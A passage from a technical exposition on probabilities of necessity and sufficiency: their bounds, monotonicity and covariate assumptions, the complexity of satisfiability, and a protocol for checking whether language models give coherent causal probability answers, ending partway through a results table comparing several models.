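Dividing these limits by P(y|x) gives the limits on PN, and dividing them by P(y'|x') gives those on PS. Here PNS lies between 0.10 and 0.50, PN between 0.167 and 0.833, and PS between 0.20 and 1. The general formulas give the same limits with 0.60 and 0.50 as the interventional answers, which the assumption provides without a trial.

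The lower limit on PN is the excess risk ratio, 1 − 1/RR, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5 if there is no confounding. A lower relative risk does not rule out a PN above 0.5. The relative risk here is only 1.2, yet PN could be as high as 0.833, which is why Tian and Pearl call the courts' rule conservative.

People who deny confounding often mean something stronger, that nothing influences both who takes the medicine and who recovers. Takers and non-takers then have the same mix of response types, not merely the same recovery rates with and without the medicine. Tian and Pearl show that this stronger assumption doesn't change the limits but adds two equations, PN = PNS/P(y|x) and PS = PNS/P(y'|x'). Suppose an AI answers 0.80 for PN and 0.20 for PS. Both are within the limits, but they imply that the medicine helps 48% of takers and 10% of non-takers, so the AI can't also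 say that the two groups have the same mix of response types.

### "It never hurts anyone"

This claim is called monotonicity. If it is true, giving the medicine to the people who now go without it can't reduce the number of recoveries, and taking it away from its users can't increase it:

P(y_x') ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x).

The table violates the second inequality, since P(y) = 0.54 and P(y_x) = 0.48. At present 540 people recover, but only 480 would if everyone took the medicine, so it would hurt at least 60 of the people who don't take it now. This harm can't be inferred from the trial alone, where the average effect is a gain of 6 percentage points, or from records alone, which can never rule out a harmless medicine.

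When monotonicity does hold, the three probabilities become exact:

PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x')

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y)

PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x',y')

The formulas for PN and PS are the general lower limits. These limits are below the true values only because they subtract the people the medicine hurts from those it helps. For the table, the PS formula gives (0.48 − 0.54)/0.30 = −0.2. A probability can't be negative, so the contradiction appears again.

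In the painkiller lawsuit, y means death, so monotonicity means the drug never prevents a death. The figures pass the test because 0.014 ≤ 0.015 ≤ 0.016.

| | No assumption | The drug never prevents a death |
|---|---|---|
| PN (Mr. A) | 1 | 1 |
| PS (Mr. B) | 0.002 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| PNS | 0.002 to 0.016 | 0.002 |

The assumption makes no difference to Mr. A's case, but it reduces Mr. B's greatest possible risk from 3.1% to 0.2%.

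If there is also no confounding, PN equals the excess risk ratio. If there is confounding, Tian and Pearl add a correction, [P(y|x') − P(y_x')]/P(x,y), to the excess risk ratio calculated from the records. In the lawsuit, that ratio is −13 and the correction is 14, so PN is 1.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a treatment is harmless. Any figures that satisfy the inequalities fit some model in which the treatment hurts nobody, but they usually also fit models in which it hurts many people. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that monotonicity may fail even in a randomised experiment, for example when a treatment benefits most people but works less well than the control in certain subgroups.

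### Measuring something else about the patients

The medicine is an example of this. It helps against strain A, where 85% recover with it and 5% without it, but does harm against strain B, where 35% recover with it and 55% without it. Suppose again that the strain is the only reason takers and non-takers respond differently.

Of the 200 takers with strain A, 170 recovered and 10 would have recovered without the medicine, so it helped at least 160 of them. Of the 200 takers with strain B, 70 recovered and 110 would have recovered without it, so it may have helped none. In total, 240 takers recovered, so PN is at least 160/240, or 0.667. The same reasoning for the non-takers gives the other limits.

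| | Ignoring the strain | Using the strain |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.50 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |
| PS | 0 to 0.80 | 0.16 to 0.80 |
| PNS | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.48 |

An AI could coherently have answered 0.6 for PN before anyone mentioned strains, but not after agreeing to these recovery rates and saying that nothing else confounds them.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) gives the general method of calculating the limits within each group and then averaging them. The averaged limits are never wider than the ordinary ones and are often narrower, because different constraints can set the limits in different groups. The covariate (the extra variable, such as the strain) can help even if it only predicts recovery and is not a confounder, provided that both the trial and the records include it.

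Kuroki and Cai apply the method to 192 breast cancer patients to ask whether a high receptor level caused deaths, assuming that cancer stage accounts for all confounding. Using the stage lowers the upper limit on PN from 1 to 0.778 and the upper limit on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168. The entire reduction comes from stage 3, where 60% of patients with a high receptor level died but only 2 of the 14 with a low level survived. So at most 14% of stage 3 patients would die with a high level and survive with a low one. The evidence for this limit is weak because it depends on only two survivors.

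### Causal diagrams

Both the arrows and the missing arrows in a causal diagram express assumptions. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2024) sorts a diagram's consequences for counterfactuals into consistency, exclusion and independence. Suppose the diagram is medicine → fever → recovery, with no other route from the medicine to recovery. By exclusion, if someone sets a patient's temperature to normal, also giving the medicine makes no difference to whether the patient recovers. An AI that accepts the diagram must therefore give the same answer about recovery in both cases. It must also accept that the medicine can't have helped a patient whose fever it left unchanged, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) can't exceed the share of patients whose fever the medicine changes.

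Correa and Bareinboim prove that three rules are enough to find every counterfactual probability that a diagram and the lower-rung distributions determine. But people can seldom draw a complete diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* turns each known part of the diagram into a constraint on the unknown shares, and a computer searches for the largest and smallest PNS consistent with all the constraints. In 1,000 simulated cases with six covariates, each measured without the others, the average width of the limits on PNS fell from 0.397 to 0.317. Five of the covariates added little, since the best single one lowered the width to 0.325 on its own.

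The search is harder when the diagram includes a variable through which the treatment acts, such as the fever, because the constraints then contain products of unknowns. The computer may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The bounds would then be too narrow, and an examiner who trusted them could fail a coherent AI.

### More than two treatments or outcomes

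The four response types are enough only when there are two treatments and two outcomes. With three of each, there are 27 types, and with ten of each, there are ten billion. A single PN is also no longer enough, because one has to specify the alternative treatment and the outcome.

Each response to treatment can also be common on its own even when few patients have the whole combination. In *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, Li and Pearl (2022) invent a trial in which 71% of elderly cancer patients die with surgery, 61% see no change with chemotherapy, and radiation cures 63%. In records of 900 patients who chose their own treatment, 7 chose surgery and died, 10 chose chemotherapy and saw no change, and 72 chose radiation and were cured. Anyone who would respond in all three ways must be among those 89 people, so at most 9.9% of patients would. Li and Pearl conclude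 that the patient should not consider radiation, but this doesn't follow, because radiation cured far more people in the trial than surgery (2%) or chemotherapy (10%).

Most of Li and Pearl's bounds were valid but not sharp, so an AI could pass an examiner's check with an answer that no causal model can produce. In an invented example with three blood-pressure treatments, their method bounds the share of patients with a certain combination of responses between 0.428 and 0.588. The newer formulas in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* narrow that range to between 0.509 and 0.588, so an answer of 0.45 would pass only the older check. Shu and Li (2026) have since proved, in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, that the newer formulas are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes.

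Covariates can narrow the bounds even more here. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2026) ask what share of people would stay healthy if they took a drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally and develop diabetes if they never took it. In their invented data, each outcome has a probability above 0.5 at the corresponding level of use, and the share who would respond in all three ways could be as high as 0.551. Grouping people by family history lowers this upper bound to 0.033, because in every group one of the three outcomes occurs in only one person in 30 at its level of use.

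When an outcome has more than two levels, monotonicity does not always let a trial determine the share of each response type. Suppose that without treatment, one of two patients would be in poor health and the other in fair health, and that with treatment, one would be in fair health and the other in good health. Each patient might improve by one level, or the first might go from poor to good while the second stays at fair. Nobody gets worse in either case, so both satisfy monotonicity, and a trial can't distinguish them. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) shows that a trial does determine the share of every response type if raising the treatment never worsens the outcome and never improves it by more than one level, though that is a lot to assume about a strong drug.

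### Do the bounds presuppose determinism?

Response types treat each patient's two outcomes as fixed in advance. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proves that the general bounds still hold if recovery depends partly on chance.

In any model with random mechanisms, the treatment and the two potential outcomes can combine in eight ways, each with some probability. A deterministic model can reproduce these probabilities with eight background states, one for each combination, if each state has the probability of its combination. Conversely, a deterministic model is a random one whose mechanisms give every outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Both kinds of model therefore allow the same joint distributions, and an examiner can use the general bounds without deciding whether the mechanisms are random or deterministic.

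The choice does matter once the AI adds an assumption such as "the medicine never hurts anyone". Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovering with the medicine and a 30% chance without it. In Watson and Beckers's models, chance operates separately in the two cases, so the probability that she would recover without the medicine but not with it is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Strict monotonicity rules out even this small probability, so every patient must either be certain to recover with the medicine or have no chance of recovering without it.

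Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity, under which the medicine never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. The test is the same as before, so the table of 1,000 patients refutes this version too. But when figures pass the test, the three exact formulas become lower limits. For Mr. B, the weaker condition (the painkiller never lowers anyone's chance of dying) allows a PS of up to 3.0%, barely below the 3.1% allowed without any assumption. So the 0.2% figure depends on the strict version. Most of the 3.0% is not caused by the drug, however. In the model that reaches it, nearly all non-users have a 2.8% risk of death with or without the drug, and imagining Mr. B on the drug exposes him to that risk again.

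Stochastic monotonicity, the weaker condition, can still be enough to decide whether to prescribe a drug. Watson and Beckers consider a trial in which 49% recover with the drug and 21% without it, and a doctor who will prescribe it only if it helps more than three times as many people as it harms. For that, the share harmed must be below 14%. With the records they invent, the general bounds allow up to 16%, but stochastic monotonicity lowers this to 11.5%, so the doctor can prescribe the drug.

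### Assumptions that only a random model can satisfy

Watson and Beckers's margin condition states that no hidden factor makes an outcome certain or impossible. For example, every patient might have between a 10% and a 90% chance of recovering, with or without the medicine. No deterministic model satisfies this condition, because all its probabilities are 0 or 1 once the background factors are fixed. The 10% margin narrows the bounds on PN for the 1,000 patients from between 0.50 and 1 to between 0.60 and 0.87. An AI that states this margin would therefore contradict itself if it also answered 0.95 for PN.

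In a test on census data about education and income, with age hidden from the analysis, assuming the correct margin of about 0.12 reduced the width of the bounds on PN from 0.344 to 0.069. Watson and Beckers call this margin optimistic because their model recorded age only as above or below 45, and recording it more finely would bring some people's probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

The other condition, soft exogeneity, limits confounding without excluding it. Hidden factors may move a person's chance of taking the treatment at most δ from the average. Setting δ to 0 amounts to randomising the treatment. In a deterministic model, each person's chance is either 0 or 1. If 40% of people take the treatment, the takers' chance of 1 is 0.6 above the average, so the model can't meet the condition for any δ below 0.6.

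Answers on the lower rungs can rule out a δ that is too small. Of the 420 patients who would recover without the medicine, 120 (29%) take it, compared with 40% of all patients. Some patients must therefore have at most a 29% chance of taking it, so δ is at least 0.114. An AI that accepts these figures can't consistently say that hidden factors shift each patient's chance by at most 5 percentage points.

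Watson and Beckers warn that a δ that passes the test may still be wrong. Setting δ to 0.15 puts PN between 0.80 and 1, which excludes the true value of 0.667. If hidden factors have so little influence on who takes the medicine, only very large differences in how patients respond could explain why it raises recovery by 30 points among takers and lowers it by 10 among non-takers. In the actual table, the medicine is taken by 73% of the people it helps, which is 33 points above the average. An AI that asserted a δ of 0.15 would have to give a wrong answer for PN, such as 0.9, to be coherent.

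## Checking a whole set of answers, and what passing leaves open

With enough answers, an examiner may be able to rebuild the whole table of response types instead of comparing answers two or three at a time. An impossible entry in the table then means that some answers in the set contradict each other.

For one two-valued cause and one two-valued outcome, the table has eight cells, because takers and non-takers are each split into people who always recover, are helped, are hurt or never recover. The cells add up to 1, so seven numbers determine all of them. Three come from the medical records, because the four observed groups also add up to 1. The other four are P(y_x), P(y_x'), the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS).

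### Rebuilding the table

For the takers, the examiner calculates the cells in this order:

- helped = P(x,y) × PN
- always recovers = P(x,y) − helped
- hurt = P(y_x') − P(x',y) − always recovers
- never recovers = P(x,y') − hurt

The third line starts with everyone who would recover without the medicine and removes the non-takers who recovered. That leaves the takers who would have recovered without it, who are either the "always" type or the "hurt" type.

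For the non-takers:

- helped = P(x',y') × PS
- never recovers = P(x',y') − helped
- always recovers = P(y_x) − P(x,y) − helped
- hurt = P(x',y) − always recovers

The seven answers are coherent exactly when none of the eight results is negative. If some population produces the answers, its cells must satisfy these equations, and a share of a population can't be below zero. Conversely, the eight results always add up to 1, so if none is negative, they describe a possible population. That population can be turned into a structural causal model by giving the background factors U eight values, one for each cell.

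Here is the calculation for the 1,000 patients, first with the true answers and then with PN changed from 0.667 to 0.125, the excess risk ratio from the trial.

| | True answers | PN = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Takers: always recovers | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Takers: helped | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Takers: hurt | 0.04 | **−0.09** |
| Takers: never recovers | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Non-takers: always recovers | 0.18 | 0.18 |
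| Non-takers: helped | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Non-takers: hurt | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Non-takers: never recovers | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The true answers reproduce the original table. If the PN is 0.125, then 21% of the population took the medicine, recovered and would have recovered anyway. Another 30% recovered without taking it. So at least 51% would recover if nobody took the medicine, but the AI's answer was 42%.

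For these seven answers, the test is equivalent to checking the limits on PN and PS derived earlier. A negative "hurt" cell among the takers means PN is below its lower limit, and a negative "never" cell means PN is above its upper limit. The table also determines every other answer about the medicine and recovery. If the AI also says what share of people the medicine hurts, or how many takers would have recovered without it, the examiner can compare its answer with the only figure that fits the table.

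### When some answers are missing

If an AI answers fewer than seven questions, or answers some of them vaguely, the examiner can treat the eight cells as unknowns and write each answer as a condition on them. "48% would recover if everyone took it" means that four of the cells add up to 0.48. "PN is 0.6" means that the helped takers make up 0.6 of all takers who recovered. "It hurts at most one person in ten" is an inequality. None of these conditions multiplies one unknown by another, so the examiner can use linear programming to check whether any table satisfies them all. With only eight unknowns, ordinary software does this at once.

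Tian and Pearl derived their bounds on PN, PS and PNS (the probability of necessity and sufficiency) with a program of this kind. An examiner can run the program before each new question to see which replies would be consistent with the AI's earlier answers.

Suppose an AI says that 60% of takers recovered, that 48% of all patients would recover if everyone took the medicine, and that 30% of non-takers would have recovered with it. It hasn't said how many patients take the medicine, but the three answers are consistent only if 60% do, because 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48. If the AI also says that most patients don't take the medicine, no table can match all four answers.

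A table in which no taker recovers would satisfy any claim about the takers who recovered, so the examiner must require the table to include some. The examiner must also allow for rounding, and can read 0.42 as anything from 0.415 to 0.425. Some statements are not linear because they multiply unknowns. One example is "Takers and non-takers have the same mix of response types", which becomes linear once the AI has said what share of people take the medicine.

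### The distance to the nearest coherent set

A pass-or-fail check treats an error of 0.01 the same as an absurd answer. A finer measure is the smallest total change to the answers that would make them coherent. Linear programming can also find this change if every answer is a share of the whole population.

In the example with the negative cell, the distance is 0.09. The AI's PN of 0.125 implies that helped takers are 3% of the population, and raising this to 12% removes the contradiction. Raising P(y_x') from 0.42 to 0.51 without changing PN also removes it, but replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The distance therefore measures the size of a contradiction without locating the error. An examiner who trusts the trial can hold its results fixed, so that only PN can change. Even then, the nearest coherent value of PN is 0.5, while the true value is 0.667.

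The units of distance also matter. If distance is measured in PN itself, the first repair is a change of 0.375, so the nearest coherent set would be the one that keeps the wrong PN and makes P(y_x') wrong too. If distance is measured in shares of the population, errors about small groups add very little to it. In the painkiller lawsuit, the only question before the court is PN, which must be 1. An AI that answered 0 would have given the opposite of the right answer, but it would be only 0.001 from coherence, because users who died make up one person in 1,000.

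### An answerer who is unsure which model is true

The test still applies to an AI that considers several accounts of the world and fully believes none of them. If we average two probability tables cell by cell, the result is also a probability table, because it has no negative cells and its cells add up to 1.

Averaging works differently for PN. Suppose an AI assigns a 50% probability to a new drug being strong and 50% to it being useless, and half of all patients take the drug in either case. If the drug is strong, 80% of people recover only if they take it, and the rest never recover. If it is useless, 20% of people recover whether or not they take it, and the rest never recover.

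| | Strong | Useless | Average of the two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took it and recovered, P(x,y) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Took it and were helped | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| PN | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| PNS | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

Averaging the PN values 1 and 0 gives 0.5, but the PN of the averaged table is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. If an AI answers 0.5 for PN and averages PS the same way to get 0.4, its answers violate the equation linking PN, PS and PNS. The equation gives a PNS of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.305, while the AI's PNS is 0.40. Its answers also fail the eight-cell test, with −0.075 in the "hurt" cell for takers.

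The AI has not counted the recovery as evidence about whether the drug is strong. A patient is four times as likely to recover if the drug is strong as if it is useless, so after learning that a patient took it and recovered, the AI should raise its probability that the drug is strong from 0.5 to 0.8. This is the updating step in Pearl's procedure, applied to models as well as to patients.

Still, 0.5 is a correct answer to a different question, "What is your average estimate of this drug's PN?" The examiner can avoid the ambiguity by asking about one patient drawn at random from those who took the drug and recovered.

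Uncertainty can also make an AI seem to contradict a claim of no confounding. Suppose it is sure there is no confounding, but thinks that 80% of patients would take the drug if it were strong and only 20% if it were useless. The fact that a patient took the drug is then evidence that it works. The AI should give 0.68 for P(y|x) and 0.50 for P(y_x), even though the two are equal in each model it considers possible. The examiner can prevent this by stating how many people take the drug.

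### The cost of checking many variables

Eight cells are enough for a medicine and a recovery, but an outcome that depends on five two-valued causes can respond to their 32 combinations in more than four billion ways. Logicians and computer scientists have asked how hard it is in general to decide whether all the statements in a list could be true in one causal model.

Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, define a formal language for each rung, in which statements compare sums and products of probabilities. They give each language a complete set of axioms, so every statement true in all causal models has a proof. They also show that a computer can decide whether a statement fits some model using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length, though the time needed may still grow exponentially.

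If the statements contain sums but no products, the problem is NP-complete on all three rungs, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) explains why the observational problem is no harder than that. The full list of probabilities for 50 two-valued variables has about a quadrillion entries. But if any model fits the statements, so does one with relatively few non-zero entries, which a computer can check quickly.

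In *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024) add the summation sign, Σ, which lets a short formula express the sum of a huge number of probabilities. With this addition, small models are not always enough, and checking gets harder with each rung.

| Rung | Complexity class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | NP^PP | A computer could check a proposed solution quickly if it could also find out at once whether most cases in a huge collection meet a condition |
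| Interventional | PSPACE | A computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, but may need exponential time |
| Counterfactual | NEXP | Even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time |

The problem on each rung is complete for its class, so it is among the hardest problems in that class. The increase is strict only if the three classes differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If the statements also contain products, the rungs become equally hard again, because all three problems are then complete for the class succ-∃R. This class concerns whether an exponentially large system of polynomial equations and inequalities, written in compressed form, has a solution in real numbers.

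In the worst case, the problem is at least as hard with a causal diagram as without one, because a diagram with every possible arrow leaves the model unrestricted. Bläser and colleagues show that it can be harder. With the summation sign and no products, adding a diagram raises the interventional problem from PSPACE to NEXP.

*Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) identifies some manageable cases. One is counterfactual statements without products or the summation sign. The running time of the paper's algorithm may grow very quickly with the number of variables and the number of values each can take, but it grows only polynomially with the length of the list of statements. The algorithm is a larger version of the program for the medicine, in which one hidden variable determines how every other variable responds, and the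 computer searches for that hidden variable's distribution. For purely observational statements, the paper can also handle many variables if the links between them are close to tree-shaped, but it proves under standard assumptions that this doesn't extend to interventional statements. An examiner should therefore ask many questions about a few variables.

These results are about checking answers of unknown origin. An answerer that calculates every answer correctly from one model is coherent without any check.

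### Why many tables fit

Passing the test means that some table fits the answers, but that table need not be the true one. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that for almost every causal model, some other model gives the same answers on the lower rungs and different answers higher up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

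The medical records don't determine the interventional answer. In any table of response types with no empty cells, moving some non-takers from "never recovers" to "helped" raises P(y_x) but leaves the records the same, because those patients still don't take the medicine and still don't recover. Moving 60 patients, enough to double the "helped" cell, would raise P(y_x) from 0.48 to 0.54.

The exchanges among takers described earlier change PN without changing the records or the trial results, so those two together don't determine the counterfactual answer either. Such exchanges are impossible only if the table has empty cells, and a table drawn at random almost never does. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general theorem with a similar exchange, shifting a little probability between background conditions that lead to different responses.

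They also give an exception, in which a coin toss determines X and Y copies X. In the medicine example, this means everyone would recover with the medicine and nobody would without it, so every patient must be of the helped type and no exchange is possible.

In their example at the opposite extreme, half the patients take a treatment, half the patients recover, and neither the records nor a trial shows any effect. One patient took the treatment and died. In one model, the treatment changes no one's outcome, so she would have died anyway. In the other, it saves half of all patients and kills the other half, so she would certainly have survived without it. Both models fit the records and the trial, so an AI could give either answer and pass.

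Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering a question on one rung takes knowledge from that rung or a higher one. For the drug, that could be knowledge of its mechanism or a good reason to think that it never harms anyone.

### Wrong answers that always pass

Suppose an AI always makes the most familiar mistake in causal reasoning, treating a correlation as an effect. It answers P(y|x) when asked for P(y_x), and P(y|x') when asked for P(y_x'). For the medicine, it says 60% would recover if everyone took it and 50% if nobody did. The true figures are 48% and 42%.

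These answers are coherent with any records. If takers and non-takers have the same mix of response types, such as 30% who always recover, 30% helped, 20% hurt and 20% who never recover, the medical records are the same as before and the interventional answers are 0.60 and 0.50. A mix of this kind exists for every pair of recovery rates.

The examiner can catch the AI only by asking about something else. If the AI says that non-takers would have recovered less often with the medicine than takers did, that answer implies confounding and contradicts its earlier ones, because an overall rate of 0.60 requires a rate of 0.60 among non-takers as well as takers. A vaguer answer, such as "sicker patients tend to avoid it", doesn't establish a contradiction, because another bias might cancel the effect of sicker patients avoiding the medicine.

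Reversing the question can also show whether an AI is answering with a correlation. Patients decide whether to take the medicine before they recover, so making everyone recover would leave the share who took it at 40%. An AI that still answers with a correlation will say 44%, the share of recovered patients who took the medicine.

An equally simple shortcut exists on the counterfactual rung. An AI asked for PN can ignore what it knows about the patient and answer with the share of all people who would not recover without the medicine, 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. This amounts to treating the two potential outcomes as independent of each other and of the patient's choice. The true PN is 0.667, but the answer passes because the cells for the takers become 0.101, 0.139, 0.019 and 0.141, none of them negative.

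The same shortcut gives 0.48 for PS, which also passes, although the true value is 0.20. For PNS it gives 0.48 × 0.58 = 0.278, although the true value is 0.22. The equation linking PN, PS and PNS requires 0.283, but if the AI rounds to two decimals, both figures are 0.28. So an AI that ignores the patient's own outcome can pass every check on these three quantities for this medicine.

If an AI treats takers like everybody else, asking it what percentage of takers would have recovered without the medicine may expose the shortcut. The records and the trial imply exactly 30%, but the AI will say 42%. Telling it about the two strains of the illness also works, because PN must then be at least 0.667. In some populations the shortcut fails immediately. In the lawsuit, for example, PN must be exactly 1, but the shortcut gives 0.986.

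### How wide the limits usually are

Passing is weaker evidence when the limits are wider. For the 1,000 patients, the limits on PN cover half of the range from 0 to 1, and the limits on PS cover 80% of it. An AI that answered the lower-rung questions correctly and then picked PN and PS at random from that range would pass 40% of the time.

In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) generated 100,000 random populations for each of four causal set-ups to find the typical gap between the limits on PNS. With both records and trial results, the average gap ranged from 0.219 to 0.483, depending on the set-up. Adding the covariates reduced it to 0.166 in all four.

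That constant figure probably reflects how the populations were generated. If there is no confounding, and the recovery rates with and without treatment are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average width is one-sixth. The figure of 0.483 has a similar explanation. The covariate in that set-up has 1,024 values, and averaging so many random rates brings both overall recovery rates close to one-half, where PNS can be anything from 0 to 0.5 if there is no confounding.

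*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, which generates its populations in the same way, shows the same pattern. When covariates are not used, the average width rises steadily from 0.214 in populations with one covariate to 0.397 in those with six. In populations with one confounder and one variable through which the treatment acts, using both reduces the average width from 0.283 to 0.231.

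Limits can be wider when the outcome has several ordered levels, such as poor, fair and good health. In 100 random samples, *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes* (2024) found an average width of 0.58 for one set of limits on a probability of causation. The average was 0.28 for another set, which the paper uses when the whole effect passes through an intermediate variable.

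Li and Pearl calculate how much adding records to a trial should narrow the limits on PNS. They find the gain is largest when both recovery rates are near one-half. For the vaccine trial described earlier, they expect the lower limit to rise by 0.22 and the upper limit to fall by 0.23. But the trial's limits are only 0.47 apart, so both changes together would leave an average width of about 0.01. The calculation for each limit assumes that a certain feature of the records is equally likely to take any possible value, and both assumptions can hold together only if the confounding is extreme. In Li and Pearl's own invented records, the limits remain 0.08 apart.

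Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular case. Mueller and colleagues invent a drug study in which the drug could have caused the recovery of anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients. Once they account for sex and assume it is the only confounder, the upper limit falls to about 1%. An examiner who invents the population can choose one with limits this narrow, so few wrong answers will pass.

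Measuring more about real patients helps narrow the possible values of the probability of necessity (PN), but seldom narrows them to a single number. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* proves that in a randomised experiment the limits on PN are still sharp when they take the covariates into account, meaning that for every value between them, some population consistent with the data has that PN.

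The limits for a subgroup can be narrower than the limits for everyone and still fall outside them. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, half of all people have one ancestry and half have another. PNS is between 0.275 and 0.5 for a person of unknown ancestry, between 0.55 and 0.75 for a person with the first ancestry, and between 0 and 0.25 for a person with the second. An AI that answers 0.4 for a stranger and then 0.6 on learning that she has the first ancestry does not contradict itself, as long as it would have answered 0.2 for the second.

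## Measuring agreement in language models

The checks so far treat an AI's answers as fixed numbers, but a language model may answer 0.48 in one conversation and 0.52 in the next, or change its answer when the examiner rewords the question. A small mismatch between two answers may therefore reflect this variation rather than incoherence. If the model's earlier answers were in its context, even a perfect match may not be evidence of coherence, because the later answers could have been generated to fit the earlier ones.

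### A test protocol

To test a model on the medicine, the examiner starts every prompt with an identical description of the 1,000 patients. Without it, the model might answer one question about a hospital's patients and the next about a trial's volunteers. The description should also state the assumptions that earlier checks depended on, such as whether a patient's luck stays the same in the imagined case.

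A description that gives exact figures mostly tests calculation. If it uses only words such as "usually", the model must make its own estimates, and these must be consistent with each other even though no single set of numbers is right.

The examiner asks each question in a separate conversation, because a model that gave the probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) in one reply could make up the first two and calculate the third from the equation that links them. Seven answers are enough to rebuild the whole table of response types. The examiner can then ask for PNS and the share of takers who would have recovered if they had taken the medicine, and compare both replies with the table.

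The examiner should ask every question in several wordings that have the same meaning. For example, "What is the probability that" can become "How likely is it that". But changing "if everyone took the medicine" to "among people who take the medicine" would turn an interventional question into an observational one.

Choosing a population with confounding also helps reveal mistakes. Without confounding, a model that confused interventional questions with observational ones would still give the right answers. For a similar reason, Potash's October 2026 test of seven models left out questions whose right answers were below 0.1 or above 0.9, because a model's answers to them would agree almost automatically.

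Extracting a model's final answer from its reply takes care, because explanations often contain several numbers between 0 and 1. When Potash applied the same extraction rules to every reply, 125 of one model's recorded answers changed.

### Noise and persistent disagreement

The last part of the protocol is a tolerance, and Potash offers a way to set one. The study tests the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each state of some hidden variable, weighted by how likely each state is:

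P(X) = Σ_z P(z)P(X|z).

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's past record. Suppose the model gives a 0.258 probability that one newspaper, which reports that the plant will stay open, is careful. It also gives the plant a 0.114 probability of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. To be coherent, the model must then give a probability of 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307 when asked directly whether the plant will close.

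Potash measures the mismatch, or residual, in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the model's direct answer is 0.35 and its other answers combine to 0.307, the residual is ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.307/0.693) = 0.20. Near one half, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The same difference in probability gives a larger residual near 0 or 1, so a step from 1% to 2% adds about as much as a step from 33% to 50%. Log-odds don't suit the consistency rule, because the right answer there is often exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds. For those questions the examiner can use the ordinary difference between the probabilities.

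To separate noise from real disagreement, Potash asked some items in three wordings. Suppose one item has residuals of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The first three average 0 and the second three average 0.4. Their variances are 0.07 and 0.01, with an average of 0.04, so the rewording noise is √0.04 = 0.2. An average over three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance. Removing it gives the typical size of the persistent part:

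√[(0² + 0.4²)/2 − 0.04/3] = 0.26.

The method compares answers within each wording, then averages the results. This order matters for PN because averages of coherent answers can be incoherent, as in the earlier example of the drug that might be strong or useless.

Averaging over k wordings divides the noise by √k, and the examiner can ignore mismatches smaller than about twice the averaged noise. The most stable of the seven models had a noise of 0.16, so with three wordings this tolerance would be 2 × 0.16/√3 = 0.18, or about 5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. The least stable had a noise of 0.64, which gives a tolerance of 0.74, or about 18 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 40 wordings. Noise also depends on the material, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it was 0.07 when the prompt gave figures and 0.43 when it gave only words. The examiner should therefore measure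 noise on the same kind of question as the test uses.

Rewording doesn't expose every misunderstanding. The three wordings in the study differ only in their opening phrase. If a model reads "if they had taken it" as referring to people who did not take it, it will probably do so in all three, and the mismatch will count as persistent. To find the cause, the examiner would have to ask the clearer versions suggested earlier.

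### Results for seven models

Potash compared seven models from six companies on 95 items, using 1,590 prompts for each model. Ninety of the items involve a hidden variable, and the other five are causal. The estimates of noise and persistent disagreement use 83 comparisons from 57 items, so their margins of error are wide.

| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) | Error against the truth |
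|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
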